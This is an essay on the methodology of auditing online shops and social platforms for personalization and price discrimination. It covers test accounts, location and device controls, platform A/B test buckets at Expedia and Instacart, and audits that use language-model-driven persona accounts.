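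In the pilot, which used 100 automated browsers, recommendations became more similar to known false claims when the browser allowed tracking, but not in a browser that blocks trackers. The increase was 0.0134 in cosine similarity, a measure that equals 1 for texts the software treats as identical in meaning. The effect is tiny, and the preliminary results include no separate figure for the control group. Still, it gives auditors a reason to keep test browsers away from other websites, even though the Google searches in the 2021 study left Amazon's pages unchanged.

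### Carry-over between requests

A platform's software probably doesn't distinguish between the history an auditor built on purpose and the carry-over from a query sent a minute earlier.

Hussein and Eldardiry chose their 20-minute wait because earlier work had found that one Google search could affect the next if they were less than 11 minutes apart. They did not measure carry-over on Amazon. Twenty-nine of these waits take more than nine hours, and the homepages saved at the end of the day still reflected the morning's products, so the effect was more than a brief reaction to the last click.

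Juneja and Mitra did not correct for carry-over in the accounts with histories, reasoning that it affected all of them equally. If every account runs the same queries in the same order, carry-over shouldn't create a false difference, but it could hide a real one. If the previous query strongly influences the next page of results, it pulls all accounts towards the same page, and the effect of older clicks may be too small to see.

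Waiting doesn't clear a platform's long-term record of an account's behavior. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, studied accounts that had expressed disinterest in a topic. When the accounts stopped expressing disinterest and resumed watching videos on the topic, it often came to dominate their feeds again. An account that has played one kind of customer is therefore a poor choice for playing another. The YouTube audit in Kyrgyzstan avoided this problem by using each account only once, but this limited it to new accounts, which a platform may treat differently from established ones.

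### Checking that the history took effect

If accounts with different histories get the same results, either the platform ignores the histories or it never registered them. These explanations have opposite implications, and an auditor can't distinguish between them from the results alone.

In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) tried to create accounts that TikTok would treat as left-leaning or right-leaning by having them passively watch many partisan election videos, but the recommendations hardly became political. They then switched to a stronger signal. Every day for three days, each account searched for five partisan channels by name, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watched ten videos from each.

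They then tested every account before using it. Their software requested recommendations without playing any, since playing a video would have added to the account's history. The researchers labelled about 60 recommended videos per account by hand. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommendations were political and more of them matched its intended leaning than opposed it. Accounts that failed got up to two more days of training. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, four of them after extra training, and the team dropped the other three. For the left-leaning accounts that passed, 45% of recommendations leaned left and 5% leaned right.

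The 17 trained accounts and five untrained ones opened the comments on 65 election videos. All saw nearly the same comments, although the order differed by political leaning on some videos. Without the check, this could have meant that TikTok had not detected the accounts' politics. Because the check showed that TikTok recommended different videos to the trained accounts, the matching comments show that it still drew their comments from the same pool.

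The Amazon homepages can serve as the same kind of check after the fact. Accounts that clicked on products got different homepages, so Amazon had registered the clicks, and missed clicks can't explain the lack of personalization in three of its sort orders. For the accounts that followed authors or searched on Google, no result shows that Amazon registered the action.

A check on an account's history should use a different output from the one under test. *Empire Amplifier* found that test accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons got fewer Kyrgyz-language recommendations while browsing than new users did. Dropping every account whose recommendations didn't match its history would have discarded this finding.

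European auditors can also use the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, to request the data a platform recorded about their accounts. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, after repeating earlier audits of how watching, liking and following affect recommendations. The files suggested that TikTok may not have taken likes and follows into account in some runs. Following didn't seem to work on the website even for accounts that were not bots. An auditor who trusted the script's log would have concluded that following someone has little effect on TikTok's recommendations, when the platform might never have received the instruction.

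### Histories unlike any real shopper's

Juneja and Mitra acknowledge that it would be hard to find a customer who adds only misinformation to a cart for seven days in a row. Their accounts interacted with one book a day and did no ordinary shopping. Such a history can show whether a platform responds to a kind of behaviour at all, but it is a poor guide to how strongly the platform responds to ordinary customers.

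The effect on real accounts could be larger than the measured one. A scripted history is more uniform than a real one but also far shorter, and years of purchases could trigger rules that a week of clicks doesn't. The mixed set in the 2020 study was slightly closer to ordinary behaviour, but all its products came from searches about vaccines.

Findings can also depend on the details of the script. Mosnar and colleagues found that slightly different topics of interest, or a change in which actions the accounts performed and how often, could produce different findings, even though repeats of the same script agreed with each other. A reproducible result may therefore hold only for one script, which is a reason to test several plausible versions of each customer.

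### Accounts driven by language models

A fixed script can't respond to what the platform shows the account. Several recent audits instead let a language model choose what an account reacts to, and they give the model very different amounts of freedom.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, used it mainly as a filter. Their 68 accounts spent a day searching for videos on topics such as vaccination, climate change or US politics, then 9 or 15 days scrolling through recommendations. The model read each video's description and transcript and judged whether it matched the account's assigned interest and stance. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest. TikTok adapted more strongly to an interest in cooking than to the polarising topics, except for US politics.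 For that topic, recommendations gradually drifted towards left-leaning videos, whereas earlier studies had found a push towards right-leaning ones.

In tests on hand-labelled videos, the model identified the topic correctly in 95% to 98% of cases and the stance in 90% to 100%. All the topic errors were false positives, which matter most when relevant videos are rare. If 50 of 1,000 recommended videos are about vaccines and the model wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it picks out about 48 irrelevant videos. The stance test would remove some of them, but the account's history could still include videos that don't fit the one the researchers assigned. The accounts also exaggerate how people behave, because they like and bookmark every video that matches their assigned opinions.

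Morosini and colleagues gave the model more freedom on X. They used census data and a survey of political types to build personas, and for each post the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account browsed both X's algorithmic feed and the chronological feed of accounts it followed. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed, polarising posts 32% and right-leaning posts 23%, while left-leaning posts showed no significant change. Toxic posts were 80% more common for left-leaning personas, but did not increase significantly for right-leaning ones. A study with only one type of scripted user could not have detected this difference.

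However, the instructions pushed the model to act at least once every five posts, whereas a person may scroll for an hour without liking anything. The researchers argue that the model doesn't have to imitate people faithfully when they compare two accounts that share a persona but differ in, for example, age. If the model likes political posts too readily, it does so on both accounts, and the error cancels when they subtract one account's result from the other's. This works only if the bias adds the same amount to both results. If the platform shows the two accounts different posts, the model's biases can affect each account differently and fail to cancel.

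Paired accounts that react to their recommendations can also build up different histories, even when they follow the same rule. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, paired accounts registered as 16 or 17 years old with accounts registered as 20 or 21, and trained both accounts in each pair on the same interest. Each account reacted to its own recommendations, so the two histories could diverge from the first day.

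The same can happen to an account and its twin. If a random difference puts one extra video in the twin's feed and the twin likes it, their next recommendations may differ more. Two scripted accounts that click on the same seven books don't have this problem. With reactive accounts, the noise can grow over time, so measuring it with one twin on the first day is a poor guide to the noise on the last. This is a good reason for the 20 accounts per condition in the study of X. Using that many accounts would make a shop audit expensive, because building each realistic history may involve purchases.

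### Effects on sellers and other users

Buying something is the most informative action a test account can take in a shop, and also the one most likely to affect other people. Juneja and Mitra considered it unethical to buy products and return them, since retailers could bear the cost, so they added products to the cart instead. They marked existing reviews as helpful rather than writing fake ones, which could have misled customers. These votes did not raise the public count because the accounts had never bought anything. The researchers also decided against using volunteers, because anti-vaccine books might have filled the volunteers' own recommendations long after the study.

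Adding products to a cart or clicking on them has milder consequences than buying them, but it can still influence recommendations. If Amazon's algorithm learns which products go together from what customers view, as the two researchers believe, every test account that clicks through a series of anti-vaccine books slightly strengthens the association between them. Forty accounts probably make no practical difference on a site of Amazon's size, but they could matter for a small seller with a few visitors a day.

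Travel sites pose a harder problem because a hotel can't sell a room while a test account holds it. The team in the 2014 study cancelled all its bookings, but they could still have cost hotels sales. Cancelling within minutes would reduce that risk, but the site might then record a customer who cancels everything, which isn't the history the auditor meant to build.

On social networks, Yan and Wu avoided likes and follows so as not to inflate public counts, and deleted their accounts afterwards. They acknowledge that avoiding likes and follows probably made their estimate of personalization too low. Morosini and colleagues, who obtained an exception from their ethics board, had their accounts like posts and follow people but never post. Shop auditors face the same trade-off when their accounts add items to the cart without buying them. This avoids harming sellers, but it doesn't test whatever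 the shop does only for people who have paid.

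## Holding location, device and server constant

Two accounts with matched histories can still get different results if one connects from Chicago and the other from New York. In 2013, that difference was enough to change prices at Home Depot. An auditor therefore has to equalize every condition the shop could react to, except the one under test. Comparing the reference account with its twin doesn't remove this need. If only the treatment account connects from the wrong location, the other two will still agree, and the effect of location will look like an effect of the tested feature.

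### Location signals and how they conflict

A shop's software can work out a customer's location in several ways. Every request carries an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and commercial databases map these numbers to places. The account may hold a delivery address and a regional setting. The browser sends its preferred languages with each request, and a script on the page can read the browser's time zone.

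Hussein and Eldardiry controlled three of these signals on Amazon: the IP address, the location in the account settings and the shipping addresses. They ran all their accounts from Mountain View, California, set each account's location to Mountain View, and entered no shipping address. This treated the accounts equally, but made them all resemble the account of a customer who has never had anything delivered.

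The signals can also contradict each other. An account with a delivery address in Ohio may connect through a server in Virginia, from a browser set to German. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024), an audit of COVID-19 misinformation in YouTube searches from the United States and South Africa, tested one such conflict. The researchers had trouble getting IP addresses in enough South African locations, so they first tried an older method, having the script report invented coordinates. They ran queries whose results were known to vary by place and found that YouTube used the IP address, not the coordinates. Without this check, they could have compared supposedly American and South African accounts that YouTube placed in the same country, and wrongly concluded that location made no difference.

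Other sites use the location the customer enters. For *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, researchers entered 32,989 US ZIP codes on the company's website and found three prices for the same package. It cost $2,760 in 74.2% of ZIP codes, $3,000 in 18.1% and $3,240 in 7.7%. Two accounts on one internet connection could have been shown different prices if the researchers had entered a different ZIP code for each.

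An auditor can find out which location signal a shop uses by varying the IP location and the delivery address independently. Four accounts cover every combination of two IP locations and two delivery addresses, and a fifth duplicates one of the four as a control. If the results change with the delivery address but not with the IP location, the delivery address needs the strictest control.

### Why the delivery address affects ranking

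Amazon's default "featured" order takes account of availability, delivery speed and costs such as shipping, according to its undated help page *Searching and Browsing for Items*. All three can depend on the delivery address. An archived Etsy page on search ranking also lists "Shop and buyer location" as a factor.

The way retailers organise their warehouses may make rankings depend more on the customer's location. Hathcock, Ravi and Sinha (2026), in *Improved Speed via Regional Fulfillment*, use a mathematical model to explain why a retailer can deliver faster after splitting a large network into smaller regions. In a regional network, a lamp may be one day away from one customer and four days away from another, even though the retailer has plenty in stock overall. If delivery speed counts in the ranking, the two customers can get different first pages of results even if the shop has no other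 information about them.

Taxes and shipping fees can make the same underlying price look different. Hannak and colleagues avoided this by comparing prices before tax and shipping. That works for measuring price discrimination, but stock and delivery speed still affect the order of results.

### The experiments of Mikians and colleagues

Mikians and colleagues measured location effects in two early studies. The first, *Detecting price and search discrimination on the Internet* (2012), found that prices for ebooks and office equipment at some popular retailers varied with the customer's location. Prices could also depend on the page the visitor came from, so audits also need to equalize the route to a product.

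Mikians and colleagues used 14 computers in the 2013 study: six in US cities, three in Spain, and one each in Belgium, Brazil, Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom. The follow-up crawl covered only retailers whose prices had already varied, and collected about 188,000 prices. At most of these retailers, nearly every product checked had different prices in different places.

Computers in the United States and Brazil tended to get lower prices than those in Europe. Finland was the most expensive location overall and was the cheaper one at only two shops. The relative gaps were largest for cheap products, where the highest price could be three times the lowest. For products costing several thousand dollars, the highest price was always less than one and a half times the lowest.

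How prices varied within a country depended on the shop. Home Depot's prices were consistently higher in New York than in Chicago and similar in Boston and Los Angeles, while Boston and Lincoln were each cheaper for some products. Amazon's prices were constant across the United States but varied between countries. In 2013, two accounts in different American cities would therefore have been a fair pair for comparing prices at Amazon, but not at Home Depot.

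How a price gap varies with the price of the product can suggest its cause. At a photography retailer, the ratio between two places' prices was the same for cheap and expensive products, which is what a percentage tax would produce. At a clothing manufacturer, prices in one location included an extra fixed amount, which could be a delivery charge. The team checked by hand that tax, shipping and customs could not explain the differences, and reported that most shops added tax and shipping only at checkout. This check matters because European shops usually include value-added tax in the displayed price, while American shops usually leave sales tax out.

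The researchers also trained one browser profile to look affluent and another to look budget-conscious. Both got the same prices when location and time were held constant. If the profiles had connected from New York and Chicago, the researchers could easily have mistaken Home Depot's regional price differences for higher prices aimed at affluent shoppers.

### Later measurements of location

Location can affect the chance of seeing a particular price, as it did on Staples' website. RetailWire's *Variable Online Pricing Gaining More Attention* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that the distance from a ZIP code's centre to a rival's store was by far the best explanation for Staples' online prices. *Mixed Pricing in Online Marketplaces* (Seim and Sinkinson, 2016) reports that the website chose at random between a high and a low price, with different probabilities in different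 ZIP codes, rather than assigning one price to each ZIP code.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price is drawn at random on each visit, and visitors see the high price 80% of the time in one ZIP code and 30% of the time in another. A single pair of requests, one from each ZIP code, can't establish the effect of location, because it will show the same price in both places 38% of the time and a higher price in the cheaper ZIP code 6% of the time. The effect appears only over many searches. If the reference account is in the first ZIP code, a twin there will differ from it in 32% of searches, and an account in the second ZIP code will differ from it in 62%.

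*The Pricing Strategies of Online Grocery*, a later study, found that online grocers' prices varied more between locations than those of physical chains. Differences between chains explained over half of the price variation, and the combination of retailer and ZIP code explained a meaningful part of the rest. MIT Sloan cites a 12-pack of Coke that Amazon Fresh priced differently in Miami and New York. The differences were not related to demographics, so a regional price isn't necessarily a response to local wealth.

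Few measurements from 2025 and 2026 isolate the effect of location. The Instacart study by Groundwork Collaborative and its partners doesn't, because shoppers in each test chose the same store. Common Dreams reports that the study found no evidence of prices based on shoppers' ZIP codes, but that finding doesn't cover differences between stores. Location could still have affected the price tests, because slides by Consumer Reports quote Instacart as saying that it assigned customers to test groups at random "by product category and location". Two accounts at different stores could therefore have been in different tests, and an auditor would have had trouble telling whether a price difference came from the test or the location.

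### Browser, cookies and membership

A browser fingerprint is a combination of details, such as software version, fonts and screen size, that a site can use to recognise a device without storing anything on it. In a May letter to retailers, House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) asked about customer data including device type, unique device IDs and battery percentage. The letter gives an idea of how many device details an auditor may have to hold constant, though it is not evidence that any retailer uses them to set prices.

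Hannak and colleagues configured their scripted browsers identically, including the screen width each browser reported. To test another browser, they changed the label by which a browser identifies itself but kept the same underlying software. This isolates the effect of the label, but a shop that examines other details might not treat a relabelled browser like the real one.

Hardware can also matter because the script on a slower machine may save the page before the last panel of recommendations has loaded. Hussein and Eldardiry reduced this risk by matching their machines down to the processor generation and memory.

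The script has to handle cookies the same way on every account. If it clears them on one account but not on its pair, the shop may treat the first as a new visitor. Sites can also store data elsewhere in the browser, such as in the cache and local storage, so the script has to keep or clear that data consistently too. Clearing the browser doesn't delete a logged-in account's history from the shop's servers.

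Login and membership can directly change prices, as with Cheaptickets' members-only hotel discounts, so both accounts in a pair need the same status throughout. If a session expires overnight, the site treats the member as a guest, and the discounts may disappear without an error message. Saving the account name shown on each page is a simple way to catch this.

### The data centre that answers

To reach a shop, a browser looks up a server's IP address in the domain name system (DNS). A large shop may rotate among several addresses, so even simultaneous requests can go to data centres with different catalogues. To prevent this, Hannak and colleagues hard-coded a DNS entry for each shop, so that all requests to that shop went to the same address.

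Even when the server address is fixed, the twin and the reference account may reach different machines, because several machines may share that address. With each page, the auditor can save the server address and any server label in the response, then check whether the two accounts' results differ more often when the labels differ.

Location experiments make it harder to hold the server constant because a shop may route customers to a nearby data centre. If requests from Boston and Tampere, Finland, go to different data centres and one has an outdated catalogue, the price differences can look like regional pricing. Sending both cities' requests to the same server address lets auditors tell the two apart, provided that the server answers both.

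### One IP address or several

If all accounts share an IP address, the shop can't infer different locations from it, but may use it to link the accounts. In their web search study, Hannák and colleagues noted they could not know whether Google or Bing used the IP address to connect visits from a browser that kept deleting its cookies.

Linking matters most when accounts have different histories. Suppose clicking on cheap hotels changes an account's results by an amount E, and a fraction λ of this effect spills over to the reference account through the shared address. The auditor then measures only

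(1 − λ)E

If the real effect is 10 percentage points and 40% of it spills over to the control account (λ = 0.4), the measured effect is 6 points. The twin account can't reveal this error because it shares the address and receives the same spillover.

Hannak and colleagues used a shared IP address in their test with real shoppers, but gave each test account its own address from a block of 256 neighbouring addresses in Boston. Neighbouring addresses usually map to the same city, and accounts are harder to link than when they share one address, although a shop could still treat the whole block as one customer. Databases that map IP addresses to locations make mistakes, so the YouTube audit checked its addresses with a lookup service.

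A shared IP address is simpler when auditors compare features such as browser labels, because no account has a history that could affect another's results. Separate addresses are safer when they compare the effects of account histories. Auditors can check whether the accounts in the block influence each other by adding a reference account on an unrelated connection in the same city.

### Blocked and incomplete pages

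A shop that suspects an automated visitor may respond with a block, a CAPTCHA, a delay or a simpler page. These responses would distort a comparison little if every account received them equally often. But an account that clicks on products and fills a cart makes more requests than one that only searches, so it may trigger them more often. The auditor could then mistake a simplified page for personalization.

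Discarding the blocked pages can still bias the result. Suppose a treatment account runs 100 searches and the shop blocks 20. Of the remaining 80 pages, 30 differ from the reference account's, or 37.5%. The true share across all 100 searches could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the blocked pages would have differed, to 50%, if all of them would have. Reporting this range is more honest than assuming that the blocked pages resemble the others, especially if the blocks cluster on certain queries.

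To start detection, the auditor can log whether each request returned a page, how long it took, how many products the page contained and whether it showed a puzzle, then compare the results between the treatment account, the reference account and the twin. A person can also run a few searches by hand in an ordinary browser to check whether the scripts receive the same kind of page.

Ulloa and colleagues treat coverage, the share of intended data they collected, as a result in its own right. They consistently obtained more than 80% of the results they wanted, and often nearly all. Their software reloads a slow page up to five times, which improves coverage but weakens paired measurement, because a page that loads on the fifth attempt arrives later than its pair. The auditor should therefore log retries. If a shop blocks one account much more than the others, the auditor should report that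 and draw no conclusion from the affected comparison.

Saved pages and logs are enough to check most of the conditions:

| Condition | How to fix it | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| IP location | Use connections of the same type in one city | Look up each address in a location database |
| Delivery address | Enter the same address everywhere, or none | Save the delivery location shown on each page |
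| Account region and currency | Choose identical settings | Save the settings page before and after the test |
| Browser language and time zone | Set both identically | Record them on a test page the auditor controls |
| Device and fingerprint | Use the same hardware, browser version and window size | Compare the accounts' fingerprints on the test page |
| Cookies and stored data | Keep or clear them on the same schedule | List the stored data before each session |
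| Login and membership | Give all accounts the same status | Save the account name and any member labels |
| Route to the product | Start every search from the same page | Log the referring page |
| Data centre | Send all requests to one server address | Log the server address and labels, and compare the twin |
| Links between accounts | Use separate nearby IP addresses for different histories | Add a reference account on an unrelated connection |
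| Bot detection | Give all accounts the same number and timing of requests where the design allows | Compare rates of blocked, slow and incomplete pages |

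## When the platform is running its own experiments

Large shopping platforms often run A/B tests on their own sites. The platform's software randomly assigns visitors to groups, called buckets, and shows each bucket a different layout, ranking or price. The company then compares what visitors in each bucket buy. Two identical accounts can land in different buckets even when their location, device and server match.

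### Three buckets at Expedia

The Expedia results from the 2014 Northeastern study show what buckets look like in the data. Hannak and colleagues compared the hotel results of 12 accounts from their experiments on operating systems, browsers and login. The Windows 7 reference account and its twin had an average Jaccard index of only 0.4 over 20 queries and ten days. Yet the reference account's hotels matched those of several accounts from the other experiments, including one that reported Internet Explorer 8 and one that was logged in. The same accounts kept matching over time, which makes stock changes or outdated data centres an unlikely cause of the differences.

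The team suspected that Expedia assigned each account to a bucket based on its cookie and kept it there until the cookie changed. They could test this with an account that deleted its cookies after every request, and Expedia gave that account a new bucket each time, as they expected. They assigned a page of the account's results to a bucket if its Jaccard index with that bucket's results was above 0.97, and no page matched more than one bucket.

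| Bucket | Accounts in it | Share of the cookie-clearing account's results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Windows 7, Internet Explorer 8, Chrome, logged in, no account, twin of no account | 62% |
| 2 | Windows XP, Linux, OS X, Firefox, twin of Chrome | 21% |
| 3 | Twin of Windows 7 | 9% |
| No match | None | 7% |

The paper exaggerates two details. It describes the buckets' results as highly disjoint, but only bucket 3's were. The results for buckets 1 and 2 had a Jaccard index of 0.9. It also states that the twin never matched its reference account, but the two matched in the login experiment, when both were in bucket 1.

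The buckets differed in which hotels appeared and in what order, but the team saw no differences in the same hotel's price. Buckets 1 and 2 had more expensive hotels near the top. Hannak and colleagues concluded that Expedia steered a subset of users towards more expensive hotels, but buckets 1 and 2 received 83% of the cookie-clearing account's searches. Nobody outside the company knew which version was normal, so bucket 3 may have been a trial of putting cheaper hotels first.

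Hotels.com also assigned visitors to three buckets with unequal odds, and the odds changed over time. On Expedia, bucket 3 seems to have received no new visitors for a few days in mid-April. On 21 April, the accounts moved to different buckets, and the team couldn't tell why.

### How buckets mislead a pair of accounts

With Expedia's odds, the chance that two fresh, identical accounts land in the same bucket is

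0.62² + 0.21² + 0.09² ≈ 0.44

The searches that matched no bucket would add only half a percentage point if they all belonged to a fourth bucket. So two identical accounts would land in different buckets about 56% of the time.

Repeating the queries doesn't help, because Expedia randomly assigned accounts, not individual queries, to buckets. Two accounts that each run 20 queries a day for ten days produce 200 pairs of pages, though all of them depend on the same two random assignments. The average becomes very precise, but it measures the difference between the two buckets.

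Adding one twin does not rule out false alarms. There is a 19% chance that the reference account and its twin share a bucket while the treatment account is in a different one. The measured noise is then close to zero, and the treatment account differs from the reference day after day, as it would if the shop were reacting to the tested feature. On Expedia, most of these false alarms would have been small, because buckets 1 and 2 showed nearly the same hotels. A large one required at least one account to be in bucket 3 and would have occurred between 4% and 5% of the time.

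The team's operating-system experiment had the opposite problem. If distance is 1 minus the Jaccard index, the Windows XP account was 0.1 away from the reference, and the twin was 0.6 away. Subtracting the twin's distance as noise gives an excess of −0.5, which makes no sense as a measure of personalization. An auditor who gets this result can at least tell that something is wrong.

Reshuffling is a problem for studies that compare accounts before and after a treatment. If an auditor had started building account histories on 21 April, the accounts would have changed buckets on the same day, and some of the resulting changes in rankings could have looked like effects of the new histories.

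### Finding the buckets

One remedy is to run many twin accounts. If a bucket receives 9% of accounts, 20 twins have a 15% chance of all missing it, and it takes 32 to cut that chance to 5%. With many accounts in every condition, each condition also gets a similar mix of buckets, so the buckets' effects tend to cancel out in the comparison. Running more queries on each account doesn't make up for having too few accounts.

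Clearing an account's cookies before each request takes fewer resources. The shop then assigns a new experiment bucket each time, so repeating queries becomes useful again and shows how common each bucket is. But deleting cookies also logs the account out and erases any history stored in them, so the method can test the effects of browser or location but not purchase history. It also fails if the shop assigns buckets by account number or internet address.

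Like the Northeastern team, auditors can also group accounts by their results. They run the same queries from all accounts, calculate the overlap for every pair, and treat accounts with near-identical results as one bucket. They can then pick a reference account, a twin and a treatment account from the same bucket. They have to group the accounts before the treatment begins. If a shop moves phone users into a bucket with more expensive products, an auditor who groups accounts afterwards will compare them only with desktop users who see the same products, and will find no difference. Because the platform can reshuffle buckets, the auditor should also check each day that the reference and the twin still match.

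Grouping accounts becomes harder when a company runs several tests at once. Five independent tests with two versions each divide accounts into 32 combinations, so few accounts will get the same version in all five. The auditor may then have to look for buckets one product or one panel at a time.

### The Instacart test

Volunteers in the September 2025 Instacart study found that they had been put in test groups that were shown different prices, rather than different rankings. Instacart had bought Eversight, which made price-testing software, in 2022. It advertised the software to retailers by telling them that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

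Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union ran one test at each of five stores, three Safeways (one in Seattle and two in Washington, D.C.) and two Targets (in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio). In four tests, volunteers on a video call followed instructions to add the same 18 to 20 items to their carts, but didn't buy anything. They chose pickup or entered the store's address so that delivery wouldn't affect the prices. The fifth test took place in a conference room about a mile from one of the Washington Safeways.

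Of the 193 usable submissions, 179 came from the online tests and 14 from the conference room. 74% of items had more than one price, and for those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. A dozen Lucerne eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper.

The totals for identical baskets varied as follows, according to the figures the organisations published:

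| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

The organisations report an average variation of about 7%. The gaps in the table average 6.3%, so 7% is a little high unless some totals went unpublished.

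The study had no twin accounts, but the pattern in shoppers' prices helped rule out some of the same alternative explanations. At each store, most shoppers belonged to one of a few price groups, in which everyone had the same price for every item. In Saint Paul, seven groups covered all but 3% of the shoppers. A price update in the middle of a test could have split the shoppers into two groups, but it is very unlikely to have produced seven. The same pattern appeared in the conference room, so the shoppers' locations can't explain it either.

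Some tests seem to have changed how large a discount looked. Everyone at one Washington Safeway saw Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some shoppers and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. An auditor who had saved only the selling price would have recorded no difference.

In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at each of 15 retailers on Instacart. They found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market.

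Instacart replied in a post titled *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart* that these were short, randomized A/B tests, which assigned customers to groups by product category and store location. Some customers temporarily saw a price slightly above the pre-test price and others a price slightly below it. The company said that neither it nor its retail partners used personal, demographic or behavioural data about individuals to set item prices.

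Separate draws for different product categories would explain why one shopper had the lowest basket total but the highest prices for peanut butter and baby carrots. If the draws had been fully independent, however, even three categories with three prices each would have produced 27 combinations, and Saint Paul had only seven groups. The draws there were probably linked, or only a few categories were in the test. Target was a special case because Instacart had no business relationship with the chain. Instacart therefore copied Target's public prices and added a markup, and it was testing how large the markup should be.

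### What the price gaps can support

The gap an audit finds between the highest and lowest price depends on how many shoppers it samples. Wheat Thins crackers at the Seattle Safeway cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers, $4.31 for another 8%, $4.69 for 22% and $4.89 for 62%. If those shares were the true probabilities, two shoppers would have a 10% chance of finding the full 90-cent gap, ten shoppers a 57% chance and 40 shoppers a 96% chance. Two randomly chosen shoppers would see prices that differed by only 24 cents on average, and they would see the same price 45% of the time.

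The published figures of 23% for single items and 7% for baskets therefore measure the extremes. They are correct as such, but two neighbours comparing their phones would usually find a smaller gap. Comparing gaps between stores is also risky, because the conference-room test had 14 shoppers, while the online tests averaged about 45, so it was more likely to miss a rare price.

The best-known number from the study is $1,200 a year. The organisations took Instacart's estimate that a household of four spends $17,424 a year on groceries and multiplied it by about 7%. This is roughly how much more a household would pay in a year if it always paid the highest total while another always paid the lowest. It assumes the household buys all its groceries through Instacart, from stores with tests like these.

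Instacart called the figure "completely wrong" and said the researchers had extrapolated short tests of one atypical basket to a whole year. The objection about time is sound. Suppose two households each spend $335 a week, and a separate coin toss each week puts each household on the high or low side of a 7% price gap. After a year, their spending would differ by about $100 on average. If the households stayed in their groups all year, the difference could reach $1,200. The study can't show which is closer to the truth, because it tested each store only once and didn't follow the same shoppers from week to week. Consumer Reports' *Letter to FTC re Instacart pricing* (2025) includes the condition "if this pricing is applied consistently", but summaries of the study often omit it.

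Another widely quoted figure, that 92% of shoppers would have paid more than the lowest total, comes from the Seattle Safeway alone. The other 8% had the lowest total, and with around 45 shoppers in a test, 8% is three or four people. In Saint Paul, about a quarter had the lowest total. In North Canton, nearly 63% had one of the two lowest, which were 38 cents apart.

Whether some shoppers "paid more" also depends on what the standard price was. Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price. If that holds for the Wheat Thins, the standard price was $4.89, and the other 38% of shoppers were getting a discount. The average price in the test, $4.73, would then have been lower than without it. As with Expedia's buckets, the cheaper version went to a minority, and outsiders didn't know what the normal version was. An auditor who had recorded prices for a few weeks before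 the test could have identified the standard price.

None of these objections affects the main finding that prices differed between shoppers, which Instacart confirmed.

### Random or targeted assignment

Instacart's claim that it assigned prices at random is harder to check. The researchers found no significant link between prices and shoppers' traits, whether they compared group averages or used regressions to consider the traits together.

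Random assignment would be likely to produce such a result, but so could a sample that is too small. Suppose basket totals at one store have a standard deviation of $3, and the researchers compare 20 shoppers with high incomes to 20 with low incomes. They would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about $2.70, but would usually miss a difference of $1. Combining all five stores would lower the detectable difference to about $1.20 if the two groups were equally large. The detectable difference would be higher for smaller groups, such as a racial minority among the volunteers. The result is decent evidence against large markups based on these traits, but only weak evidence against small ones.

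The evidence on shopping history is even more limited. It comes only from the two Target stores, where Instacart was testing its own markup, because the team didn't ask about shopping history in the Safeway tests.

Instacart had customer data it could have used to target prices, but nothing in the price data suggests that it did. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Instacart* (2026) states that the company used personal data from Acxiom and Epsilon, two of the largest American data brokers. According to Groundwork Collaborative, Instacart could also use age, household income and purchase history in its experiments. The company told the researchers that consumer brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data for discounts and promotions.

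Test accounts could show more directly than volunteers whether a platform uses account history to assign experiment buckets, because an auditor can decide at random which accounts get which history. If the platform assigns buckets at random, each bucket should contain the same mix of histories, apart from chance differences. The auditor would compare how accounts with each history are distributed across buckets, since everyone within a bucket sees the same thing.

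The cookie-clearing account at Expedia kept the same browser and location while its bucket changed, so neither could have determined the bucket on its own. But they could still have influenced the odds. For example, a site might place 62% of Mac users and 52% of Windows users in the bucket with expensive hotels, and each user's bucket would still look random. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an auditor would need about 380 fresh cookies for each type of computer. A script could collect these, but it would have to send the Mac and Windows requests at the same time, because Expedia's odds changed from week to week.

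A platform can also assign prices randomly at one level while targeting at another. Instacart could have tested higher prices at some stores than at others and still randomly assigned prices to the customers within each store.

### Whether a random bucket is personalization

Hannak and colleagues treat differences between A/B test versions as noise in their example of Safari and Firefox users, but in their results they call Expedia's A/B tests a new form of personalization. Expedia's tests fit their broad definition of personalization because the test buckets depended on the user's cookie.

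Differences between buckets can be called either noise or personalization, depending on what the auditor is testing. They are noise in a test of whether the browser matters, since the browser didn't cause them, but they are part of what the auditor is looking for in a test of whether the shop persistently treats customers differently. Still, "personalization" suggests that the shop knows something about the person, and random assignment to a bucket requires only recognising a returning visitor. It is clearer to call the finding a randomized price test, and to reserve "targeted" for cases where a trait or past behaviour changes a customer's odds of getting a particular price.

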